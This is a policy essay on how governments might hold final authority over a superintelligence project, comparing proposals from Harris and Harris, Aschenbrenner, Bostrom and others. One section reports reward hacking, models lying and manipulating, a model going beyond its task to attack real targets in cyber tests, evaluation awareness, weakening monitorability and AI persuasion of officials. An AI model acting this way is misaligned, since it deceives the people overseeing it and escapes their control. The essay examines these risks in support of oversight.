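AI could reduce the number of researchers the government needs. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). But the government's team would need access to the lab's best models, and it would still have to judge whether the AI's changes were safe.

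With a budget near $100 million and protection from political firings, the government could probably staff its own testing and emergency shutdown teams within a year or two, and teams for everyday operation somewhat later. But for at least the first few years, probably only the people who built the system could safely retrain it.

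## Which body should own the project, and who should run it?

If only the people who built a superintelligence can safely retrain it, any workable design has to keep the labs' researchers on the project. The published designs mostly do this, but they differ on who should own the project, who may overrule the researchers and who pays. They range from a partnership with the Energy Department to a company that the government promises never to take over, and none of them assigns all six decision rights.

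### A partnership with the Energy Department

Harris and Harris asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies which part of the government should own the project. They concluded that if a single department were in charge, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. The department has little experience with the computers that train modern AI, but it knows supercomputers in general, infrastructure, security, nuclear nonproliferation and energy. Defense and intelligence agencies such as the NSA and the CIA would support it. The department could sponsor a group of research centers run by contractors, as most of its national laboratories are.

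The frontier labs would join the project as partners. The government would supervise at a high level but closely monitor security, control of the AI, and the chain of command, meaning who may give the AI instructions and confirm them. Officials could also talk to technical researchers without going through executives or policy teams.

Putting the Energy Department in charge would separate control of the system from its main user, an advantage that Harris and Harris don't discuss. The Pentagon would have to ask the department for access, as it once had to ask the Atomic Energy Commission for bombs. That earlier separation gradually disappeared within about 15 years, so Congress would need to protect the new one by law.

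The bigger weakness is that monitoring doesn't give the government the power to decide. Harris and Harris don't explain what happens if the monitors find a problem and the lab disagrees. The lab would lead the work on capabilities, but a training run that makes a model more capable can also make it harder to control. For the government to have final authority, a monitor's objection would have to stop the work until a senior official ruled on it.

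Harris and Harris want the country to keep the option of not building a superintelligence at all if nobody can control it. Until the control problem is solved, they would have the project build the narrowest tools that give the United States a lasting advantage. Labs with investors to repay would find that restraint difficult, so the government would have to make at least this decision.

### A merged lab under government command

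Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture of the labs, the cloud companies and the government that would in practice belong to the national security state. He trusts the government to command it because courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He writes that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He doesn't name the case, but OpenAI's nonprofit board had fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

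That episode is good evidence that a lab's board can't reliably overrule its chief executive. It is weaker evidence of how well the government would do. Aschenbrenner defers the details of the venture, though he suggests that the Senate should confirm its key officials. He concedes that his version would give the private sector an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since the merged lab would have the whole system.

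Aschenbrenner would also bring in allies, on the model of the 1943 Quebec Agreement. The United States and Britain agreed not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to the bombing of Japan. An ally with the same right over a superintelligence would share final authority over its use. This might prevent a reckless decision, though a president with only hours to act might not wait for the ally's consent.

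### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has centralized development and asks what would make the project safer. She suggests that the government might centralize it without owning the labs, by claiming most of the computing power under the Defense Production Act.

Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Congress would give it the power to approve or forbid the training of large models and their use inside the project. Staff would have to present a safety case at four points:

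- before training begins
- after the first stage of training
- before anyone in the project uses the model
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

Each approval would need a supermajority of the board. The proposal doesn't set the board's size, but if it had five members and a two-thirds rule, approval would take four votes. Two experts could then block a training run that the president wanted.

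The president could order an immediate halt without asking the board, but the board would decide when training resumed after a long pause. This makes training easier to stop than to restart, which is sensible if the main danger is an uncontrollable system but could lose the project its lead if a rival is a few weeks behind.

The board would have no say over how the government uses the system strategically. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves that to policy officials and treats the concentration of power as outside her subject. Her design could therefore prevent an unsafe training run, but it would not stop the president from misusing a safe system.

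The board's independence would also depend on whether the president could fire its members. One of the bodies she models it on is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding safety rules. In June 2025 Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. Qualified replacements would be hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk.

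### Leaving the labs to their shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development to one or more private companies whose shares people and governments all over the world could buy. The host government, most likely the United States, could ban unsafe products, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and vet its staff. In return it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

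The company would make this promise hard to break by keeping some data centers, and perhaps copies of the weights, in other countries. Bostrom also describes a technical version in which several foreign governments would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the American data centers. The data centers would shut down if too few signals arrived.

The United States would keep the right to stop the system but deliberately give up the means of taking it over. Bostrom sees this as a strength, because the company and the government could each restrain the other. The basic model works without the foreign keys, which seem much harder to accept because a group of other countries could use them to switch off a system that America was relying on in a war.

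Bostrom also argues that his model would spread influence more fairly than a national project. He compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. A project that belonged equally to all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, would score 0.96.

This comparison equates owning shares with having influence, but Bostrom's own example includes shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If the founders held 1% of the shares with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders who want to keep control would have little reason to agree to that.

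Bostrom's best precedent is the arms industry. The government has substantial control over Lockheed Martin without owning it, because the government is the company's main customer, grants its security clearances and places staff in its factories. The AI labs sell mostly to businesses and the public, so the government has less influence over them as a buyer. Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly, and suggests putting officials inside the company or creating an oversight board. Those additions would bring his model closer to Harris and Harris' partnership.

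### How the designs divide the six rights

The table fills some gaps with the most natural reading of each proposal.

| Decision right | Energy Department partnership | Merged lab | Centralized project with a board | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | The labs, under government monitoring | Government leadership | The board, for large models | The company, unless the government forbids it |
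| Release | The project, if it can sell the model securely | The government at first, companies later | Unclear for the public; the board for internal use | The company, unless the government forbids it |
| Use | A chain of command that no one person controls | The government for military uses | Policy officials; the board for research uses | The company and its customers, within the law |
| Modify | The labs, under monitoring | Unclear | Technical staff, with board approval for major steps | The company |
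| Transfer | Unclear, under very strict security | The government, perhaps with allies | Unclear | The company, within export rules |
| Stop | Unclear | The government | Any technical employee briefly, the president or the board | The government, and possibly a group of other countries |

The four designs are most precise about starting and stopping, and vaguest about transfer, which nobody can reverse. A design combining parts of them could have the Energy Department own the site and hold the weights, let lab employees run the system, and require a board's approval for each large training run. This would give the government a better claim to final authority than any of the four designs alone. It would still need rules on who may use the system and a way to pay the labs' investors.

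### One project, several, or an international one

Merging the labs is a separate choice from putting the government in charge of them. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very unsure about this, but thinks nobody should be confident that centralizing is a good idea.

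Most of the other effects could help or hurt. Western labs would no longer race each other, but China might respond by merging its own labs and speeding up. Pooling all the chips could extend the American lead, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could shorten it. Thieves would have fewer targets, but one of them would be far more valuable. Forethought supports these points with reasoning rather than measurements, so they are more useful as a list of things to check than as a forecast.

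A single project would make final authority easier to exercise, because officials would have one site to guard and one organization to give orders to. But the government would lose the alternative suppliers that let it drop Anthropic, and the outside experts who could tell officials that the lab's account was wrong. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's model and compete to sell their versions. That would restore competition in services, but everyone would still depend on the same lab for the underlying model.

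Forethought has also studied a joint project between governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), though it doesn't plan to continue that work. One possible model is Intelsat, a consortium of countries that began building a worldwide satellite network in 1964. As Bostrom describes it, a member's votes depended on how much it invested in and used the network. A second chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority.

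Comsat, the American member of Intelsat, was a private company that Congress had created. It started with about 61% of the votes and managed the network for the other members. The American share fell as other countries invested more. An Intelsat for AI would probably give the United States final authority at the start and a gradually shrinking share of it later.

In exchange, other countries might give up their own projects. Intelsat is a discouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union set up a rival network called Intersputnik. Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia. They think any deal would need technology that lets each side verify the other's conduct, and that this technology is years away.

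### Confiscation, or no government control at all

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the labs from their owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to "oligarchs". When some readers thought he wanted a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies.

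His strongest evidence comes from the labs' staff. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. If the people building a technology believe the risk is that high, it is hard to see why their shareholders should decide whether to keep building it.

The legal reply is that the government would still owe the owners just compensation. A reader pointed Ackerman to France, which paid its industrialists heavily when it nationalized their companies in the 1980s, after the Constitutional Council rejected the government's first compensation plan as too low. Ackerman objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state. A better reply is that this danger is real, but a seizure would give the security state the whole system, while the researchers who understand it could still resign.

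In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. He argues that competition between firms reveals which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms to support and which uses to develop. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

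Thierer's case is strong for most uses of AI, such as customer service or drug research. The best reply is Aschenbrenner's argument that competition can identify the best product but can't determine who should control a decisive weapon. He adds that government weapons projects have not stopped private industry from growing afterward. Boeing, for example, built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

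Which of them is right depends mostly on how decisive superintelligence turns out to be. If several companies and countries reach similar systems gradually, Thierer is probably the better guide. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman has said that a government project might be the better way to build AGI but doesn't seem very likely on the current path.

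### What investors would want in return

Harris and Harris propose that the government pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund, and that private investors pay for making the system more capable. Once the project had a model it could sell securely, the profits would go to the original investors, perhaps in proportion to each lab's market value when the labs merged. The government could also offer the investors tax breaks.

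The payments to investors would be very large. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. If the two merged at those valuations, Anthropic's investors would get about 56% of the payments. If all the investors expected 10% a year, a hypothetical rate, the project would owe them about $315 billion annually, more than Harris and Harris expected the big cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

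If investors' returns depended on releasing models, holding one back would cost them a great deal, so they would press the project to release it. The government could promise them a fixed return regardless of release, but taxpayers would then bear much of the cost that the plan was supposed to spare them. Keeping investors' representatives out of decisions about release and safety would be a cheaper protection.

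Officials would feel the pressure even without a formal deal. The St. Louis Fed attributed around 38% of real US growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, according to Futurism, though some economists dispute the analysis. A president who ordered a long halt might cause a recession, and that risk gives the labs some real authority over a decision that is formally the president's.

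Harris and Harris recommend that Congress fund the project with "no-year" money, which it could still spend after the fiscal year ended. This would protect the project from budget standoffs, but Congress would lose a regular chance to threaten to cut off funding.

### What a government shareholding buys

The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress, according to the Cato Institute think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These stakes give the government very different amounts of control.

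The largest of these stakes is in Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company but got no board seat, and it agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It can profit from the shares, but they give it none of the six decision rights.

The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel is much more powerful. A golden share lets its holder veto listed decisions, however small the holding. The U.S. Steel list includes closing certain plants and moving production abroad. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its Granite City, Illinois, plant after the administration reportedly threatened to use the veto. The government had final authority there because it got its way even though the company disagreed.

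The deals under discussion for AI look more like Intel's. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman suggested that other leading labs put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. OpenAI's 5% would be worth $70 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

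The administration is divided over government stakes in AI labs. Trump answered "I might" when asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He firmly rejected nationalizing the frontier labs in the same interview, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, opposes even partial ownership (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI*).

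Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*).

| Holding | Decision rights it would carry |
|---|---|
| 5% of a lab, on Intel's terms | None |
| 5% with ordinary votes | None in practice |
| 50%, as Sanders proposes | Influence over who sits on the board, if the shares carry votes |
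| A golden share | A veto over whatever it lists, such as moving the weights abroad or starting a very large training run |

Even if the government owned half of a lab, it would have to work through directors and managers, because shareholders don't vote on training runs. A golden share would let it act faster, but only to block decisions.

Owning shares can also weaken the government as a regulator. If the government held a $70 billion stake in OpenAI, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $7 billion. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) points out that a lab might therefore see a small public stake as political insurance. He would put the shares in a separate public fund, cap or suspend their votes, and keep them away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted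 by Buntz, expects foreign customers to stop trusting a lab that the US government partly owns.

Kalash's advice seems right for a stake meant to share the profits. If the government wants a veto, it should get one through a law that applies to every lab and a court can review. A golden share is quicker to arrange, but its terms depend on a private bargain between a company and whoever is president.

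### How China controls private labs

China's government has considerable authority over private AI companies that it neither owns outright nor runs. This authority extends to the companies' staff and investors as well as their technology.

Harris and Harris collect press reports about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Local governments called headhunters who had tried to recruit DeepSeek's staff and told them to stop. Investors had to go through the Communist Party committee of Zhejiang province before approaching the company. An American project would have no comparable way to stop its researchers from leaving.

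The Chinese state also buys small stakes in companies. In April 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The state later took similar stakes in Alibaba subsidiaries. By comparison, the US government owns about 10% of Intel but has no board seat.

Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party organizations operate inside them. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the committee's formal powers are weaker, but it can tell officials what the company is doing and tell managers what officials want. This makes the government better informed, which shifts more of what Aghion and Tirole call "real authority" to the state.

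Since August 2023, licensing rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they largely don't cover training or internal use. China also restricts the export of some algorithms. Regulators can also stop a service abruptly. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company had sold shares in New York.

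These tools would be much weaker in the United States. A Chinese company has little hope of defeating the government in court, and officials can punish it in many unrelated ways, so a state shareholder with a 1% stake has the whole government's authority behind it. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases. If the US government copied the shareholding without China's political system, it would gain little more than a board seat.

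Investors have paid part of the cost. Didi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion and left the New York Stock Exchange. Harris and Harris note that China was screening DeepSeek's investors while trying to reverse a collapse in foreign investment, although a weak economy and tension with the United States also drove investors away. Travel limits keep researchers in the country, but they probably also discourage Chinese scientists abroad from coming home.

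It is harder to judge how much the passport restrictions harm innovation. DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's best public model on many tests in January 2025, and DeepSeek's chief executive has named American chip controls as his main constraint. But the reports of passport restrictions came after R1, so the model's success doesn't show that those restrictions are harmless.

The state's control over release also harms Chinese users. The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots routinely refuse to discuss the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square.

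## What if the superintelligence does not follow orders?

Even a government with China's powers over its labs would lack final authority if the system did not carry out instructions as people meant them. An official gives an order to the lab, and the lab's operators pass it to the system. Law, contracts and custody help only with getting the lab to comply. If the system does not carry out the order as intended, it matters little whether the government or the lab had the right to decide.

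Harris and Harris concede in two footnotes that a superintelligence may be impossible to control "in any meaningful way", and they say that whether it can be controlled should be a "huge factor" in national strategy. They still want the country to prepare for a project, partly because they think China might build a superintelligence first. But they expect the advantage to go to whoever "builds and controls" the system, so their case for a project is considerably weaker if nobody can control it.

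### A system with other aims

A model picks up its aims in training, where it learns whatever earns a reward, and this may differ from what its developers wanted. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at CAISI until 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that today's training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

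Labs have trouble rewarding the right behavior even in current models. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after finding unwanted behavior, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian summary of an Axios investigation. An internal review then found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including poorly designed tasks and opportunities to cheat.

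A system with the wrong aim becomes more dangerous as it grows more capable, because the government's means of control are partly software. Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If so, passwords and encryption keys might keep out a lab's disgruntled employees but not its model.

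### Work that nobody can judge in time

A system could share the government's aims and still be outside its control, because officials can't judge what they are approving. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the British prime minister about this in November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, AISI wrote that the average OpenAI researcher now directs almost six eight-hour workdays of AI work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

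Suppose a project has 200 researchers, each with AI agents that do six workdays of work a day, for a total of 1,200. If the government has 20 reviewers who can each check ten workdays of work a day, they will see a sixth of it. (All these numbers are invented except the six workdays per researcher.) AISI warned that companies in this position would have to let other AI systems do the checking, and that errors they missed could affect the next generation of models. It called its conclusions conjecture, since shortages of computing power and data could slow everything down.

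More reviewers wouldn't help with work that people can't understand. In November an unreleased version of Claude helped Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for 167 years. A proof is fairly easy to review, because people or software can check each step. If an official asked for a way to disable an enemy's radar, no one could check the plan like this, since its effects would depend on facts about the world that the official might not know. The official would approve the plan, but the system would have most of the real authority over it.

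The government could accept only plans that its own experts can understand. This seems sensible for most work, but it gives up some of the system's advantage, and officials would be most tempted to drop the rule in an emergency.

### Advice that changes the order

The system could also get its way by influencing what officials want. Harris and Harris think AI models already have meaningful persuasive abilities, and Christiano counts persuasion and politics among the advantages AI systems could have over people.

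The system could persuade without lying. A president deciding whether to pause the project would probably ask it how quickly China was catching up, and it could determine the president's decision by carefully choosing which facts to report. The earlier test for final authority wouldn't detect this, because the president's choice would take effect and everyone could confirm that it had.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons protects against one disloyal insider, but it does much less if both people rely on the same adviser. A project could instead let some officials who never consult the system order a halt. They would be less informed, so they would probably order some unnecessary halts.

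### What tests of current models have found

In an October 2026 review, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (aims or behavior that differ from what a model's developers intended). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* likewise says that METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low.

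This is reassuring about today's models but not about a national superintelligence project, which would exist to remove the limit on capabilities. Anthropic already raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The second report also disclosed that the company had missed a gap in one of its classifiers for eleven months.

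In July, AISI testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had allowed internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards, so the 21% rate isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

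Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Officials therefore couldn't rely on a model's answers about which actions are wrong to predict how it would act.

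Tests are also becoming harder to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a British government evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under test in 96% of cases. If suspicion changes how a model behaves, good test results show only how it acts when it thinks someone may be checking.

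It is unclear how much test awareness changes a model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic found test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Tests can make a model look either better or worse than it is in real use. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. So tests can still help a government choose between two models, but they can't establish that a superintelligence would obey the government.

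Officials could rely more on monitoring the system while it works, but that is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### Build narrower systems first

Harris and Harris would first build narrow tools that they call "denial capabilities." They blacked out most of their description of these tools, so outsiders can't judge how narrow the tools would be or whether they would work. They accept that such a tool is useless if it behaves unpredictably or has serious side effects. They would have the project keep assessing its control techniques and use the results to decide what to build and when.

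A tool with one job is easier to test than a general-purpose system, and officials are more likely to understand it. But labs usually adapt specialized products from a general model, so the project might have to build the dangerous general model first. Harris and Harris also want to balance control against an "imperative for speed", and a project under pressure to move fast could keep widening what its narrow tools are allowed to do.

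### Limit how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argue that competition has benefits but that people must deliberately preserve their control of the future, and they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

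Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI does suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If the trend AISI found continues, labs might reach that limit soon.

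As a shared measure, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its loss and perplexity over $N$ pieces are:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so a limit would forbid models whose loss falls below a certain level.

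Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but criticized the measure. His main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that uses rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The last column is an internal Anthropic capability index.

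| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily game the measure and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. That could make control harder, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. By contrast, Anthropic's larger recent models have done better on its automated misalignment tests, although this result is less certain because models can be aware that they are being tested.

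Kaplan prefers combining several measures, including tests of finished models, outside auditors based at the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build its successor. This combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but also harder for governments to write into an agreement.

Perplexity still has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in Biden's rescinded reporting order, so the order would have missed them.

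### Prohibit superintelligence by treaty

Miotti wants the United States to ban developing superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. He calls superintelligence the "ultimate principal-agent problem" and sees no technical solution that would let people stay in control. A ban would also stop a less careful company or country from building superintelligence after a careful one had decided not to.

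He thinks countries could verify the ban because the industry depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia produces most of the best designs. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large data center in the United Arab Emirates. Countries in the agreement could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation.

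Kaplan's disclosure partly supports this plan, though it also shows that models need less computing power than many people assumed. By a rough calculation, $10^{26}$ operations would keep 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for about three months, which would be hard to hide. But many of Anthropic's models used far fewer operations. Miotti himself warns that better algorithms and hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

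The treaty would also have to define what it banned, and the dispute over perplexity shows how difficult that would be. Inspectors who find a data center by satellite still can't tell whether the model inside is about to become superintelligent.

Miotti concedes that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation, but replies that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The world has survived those failures, but if Miotti is right about superintelligence, it might not survive even one comparable failure to control that technology.

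The treaty's prospects depend mostly on whether governments believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, because it would be endangering itself, but one that thought it could control the system would have a very strong reason to.

### Rivals might sabotage the project

Rival countries might try to stop an American superintelligence project even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would have good reason to sabotage any bid for dominance. Everyone would be in danger if the country building the system lost control of it, and a country that kept control could dominate its rivals. A rival therefore has reason to attack the project whether or not the system follows orders.

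They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking a data center. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend clearly communicating the steps of escalation, being more transparent about data centers, and building them far from cities.

The incentive they describe seems real, and Harris and Harris's account of a cheap attack on a data center suggests that sabotage could be feasible. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a country that wanted to stop a superintelligence would have to attack first, probably on uncertain intelligence. If it misjudged the American response, it could start a war over a project that would have failed anyway.

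Sabotage might also fail to prevent superintelligence. Security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might let an American lab get close, steal what it needed, sabotage the lab and finish the work itself. A system completed by China would be no easier to control.

A narrow denial capability could provoke the same response, because Hendrycks and colleagues count a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure as a bid for dominance. Sharing information about the project might calm a rival, but it would also show the rival where to attack.

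### Does state leadership make the problem better or worse?

The best argument for state leadership is that a government could halt every domestic lab at once. Private labs hesitate to stop because their competitors might continue. OpenAI wrote that its September 2026 pause came "at a real competitive cost". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even as Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown.

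A government could also check that a halt was real by stationing officials at the data center. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider could confirm either date.

The best argument against state leadership is that a national project would probably exist because officials wanted to beat China. Suppose training the next model now carries a 20% chance of losing control, and six more months of safety work would cut this to 10% but give China a 15% chance of finishing first. If American officials consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they start now, because waiting raises the chance of a disaster from 20% to $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.10 = 23.5\%$. If they consider it only half as bad, the weighted risk of waiting is 16%, which is lower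 than the 20% risk of starting now, so they wait.

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision depends on officials' view of China. National security officials would probably take the more pessimistic view, and their Chinese counterparts could make the same calculation. If each country could be sure the other was waiting, the 15% would disappear and waiting would clearly be better. State leadership might therefore end the race between American labs but worsen the race between countries, unless it also led to an agreement that each side could verify.

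A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a project would also find it hard to stop. Secrecy would make stopping even harder. METR was able to publish its criticism of Anthropic's risk report, but officials could classify a similar review of a national project.

Better management might not make superintelligence safe, whether the government or the labs have final authority. Amodei argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, the main benefit of putting officials in charge would be that they could decide not to build the system. Christiano's own judgment is that the chance of an AI takeover is roughly 50% if people build AI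 as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

A government power to halt training would probably help with this problem, but a national race to build superintelligence would probably make it worse. Congress could grant that power without starting a race, as Amodei's proposed law would do. If Congress did start a national project, it would need to settle the conditions for stopping before training began, because Christiano warns that shutting down a system that is already out of control is harder than it sounds.

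## Who would check the government's own use of it?

If a law gave the government final authority over a superintelligence, particular people would hold that authority, perhaps the president, a cabinet secretary, or a project director few voters have heard of. In 2026, the February ban on Anthropic and the June export order both came from the president or his appointees, and Congress had no part in either.

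Each possible holder of final authority has a weakness. A president is elected, but one in a second term can't run again. A secretary answers to the president, who can fire anyone who objects. Congress includes the president's opponents, so it is a good place to settle general rules, but its 535 members can't approve an operation within the hour. Project officials would know the most about the system but would be the least accountable to voters. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project for four years might have more power than any leader in history.

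### Orders that no longer need people

Until now, anyone who wanted to break the law on a large scale has needed helpers who might refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and the House began considering impeachment within days.

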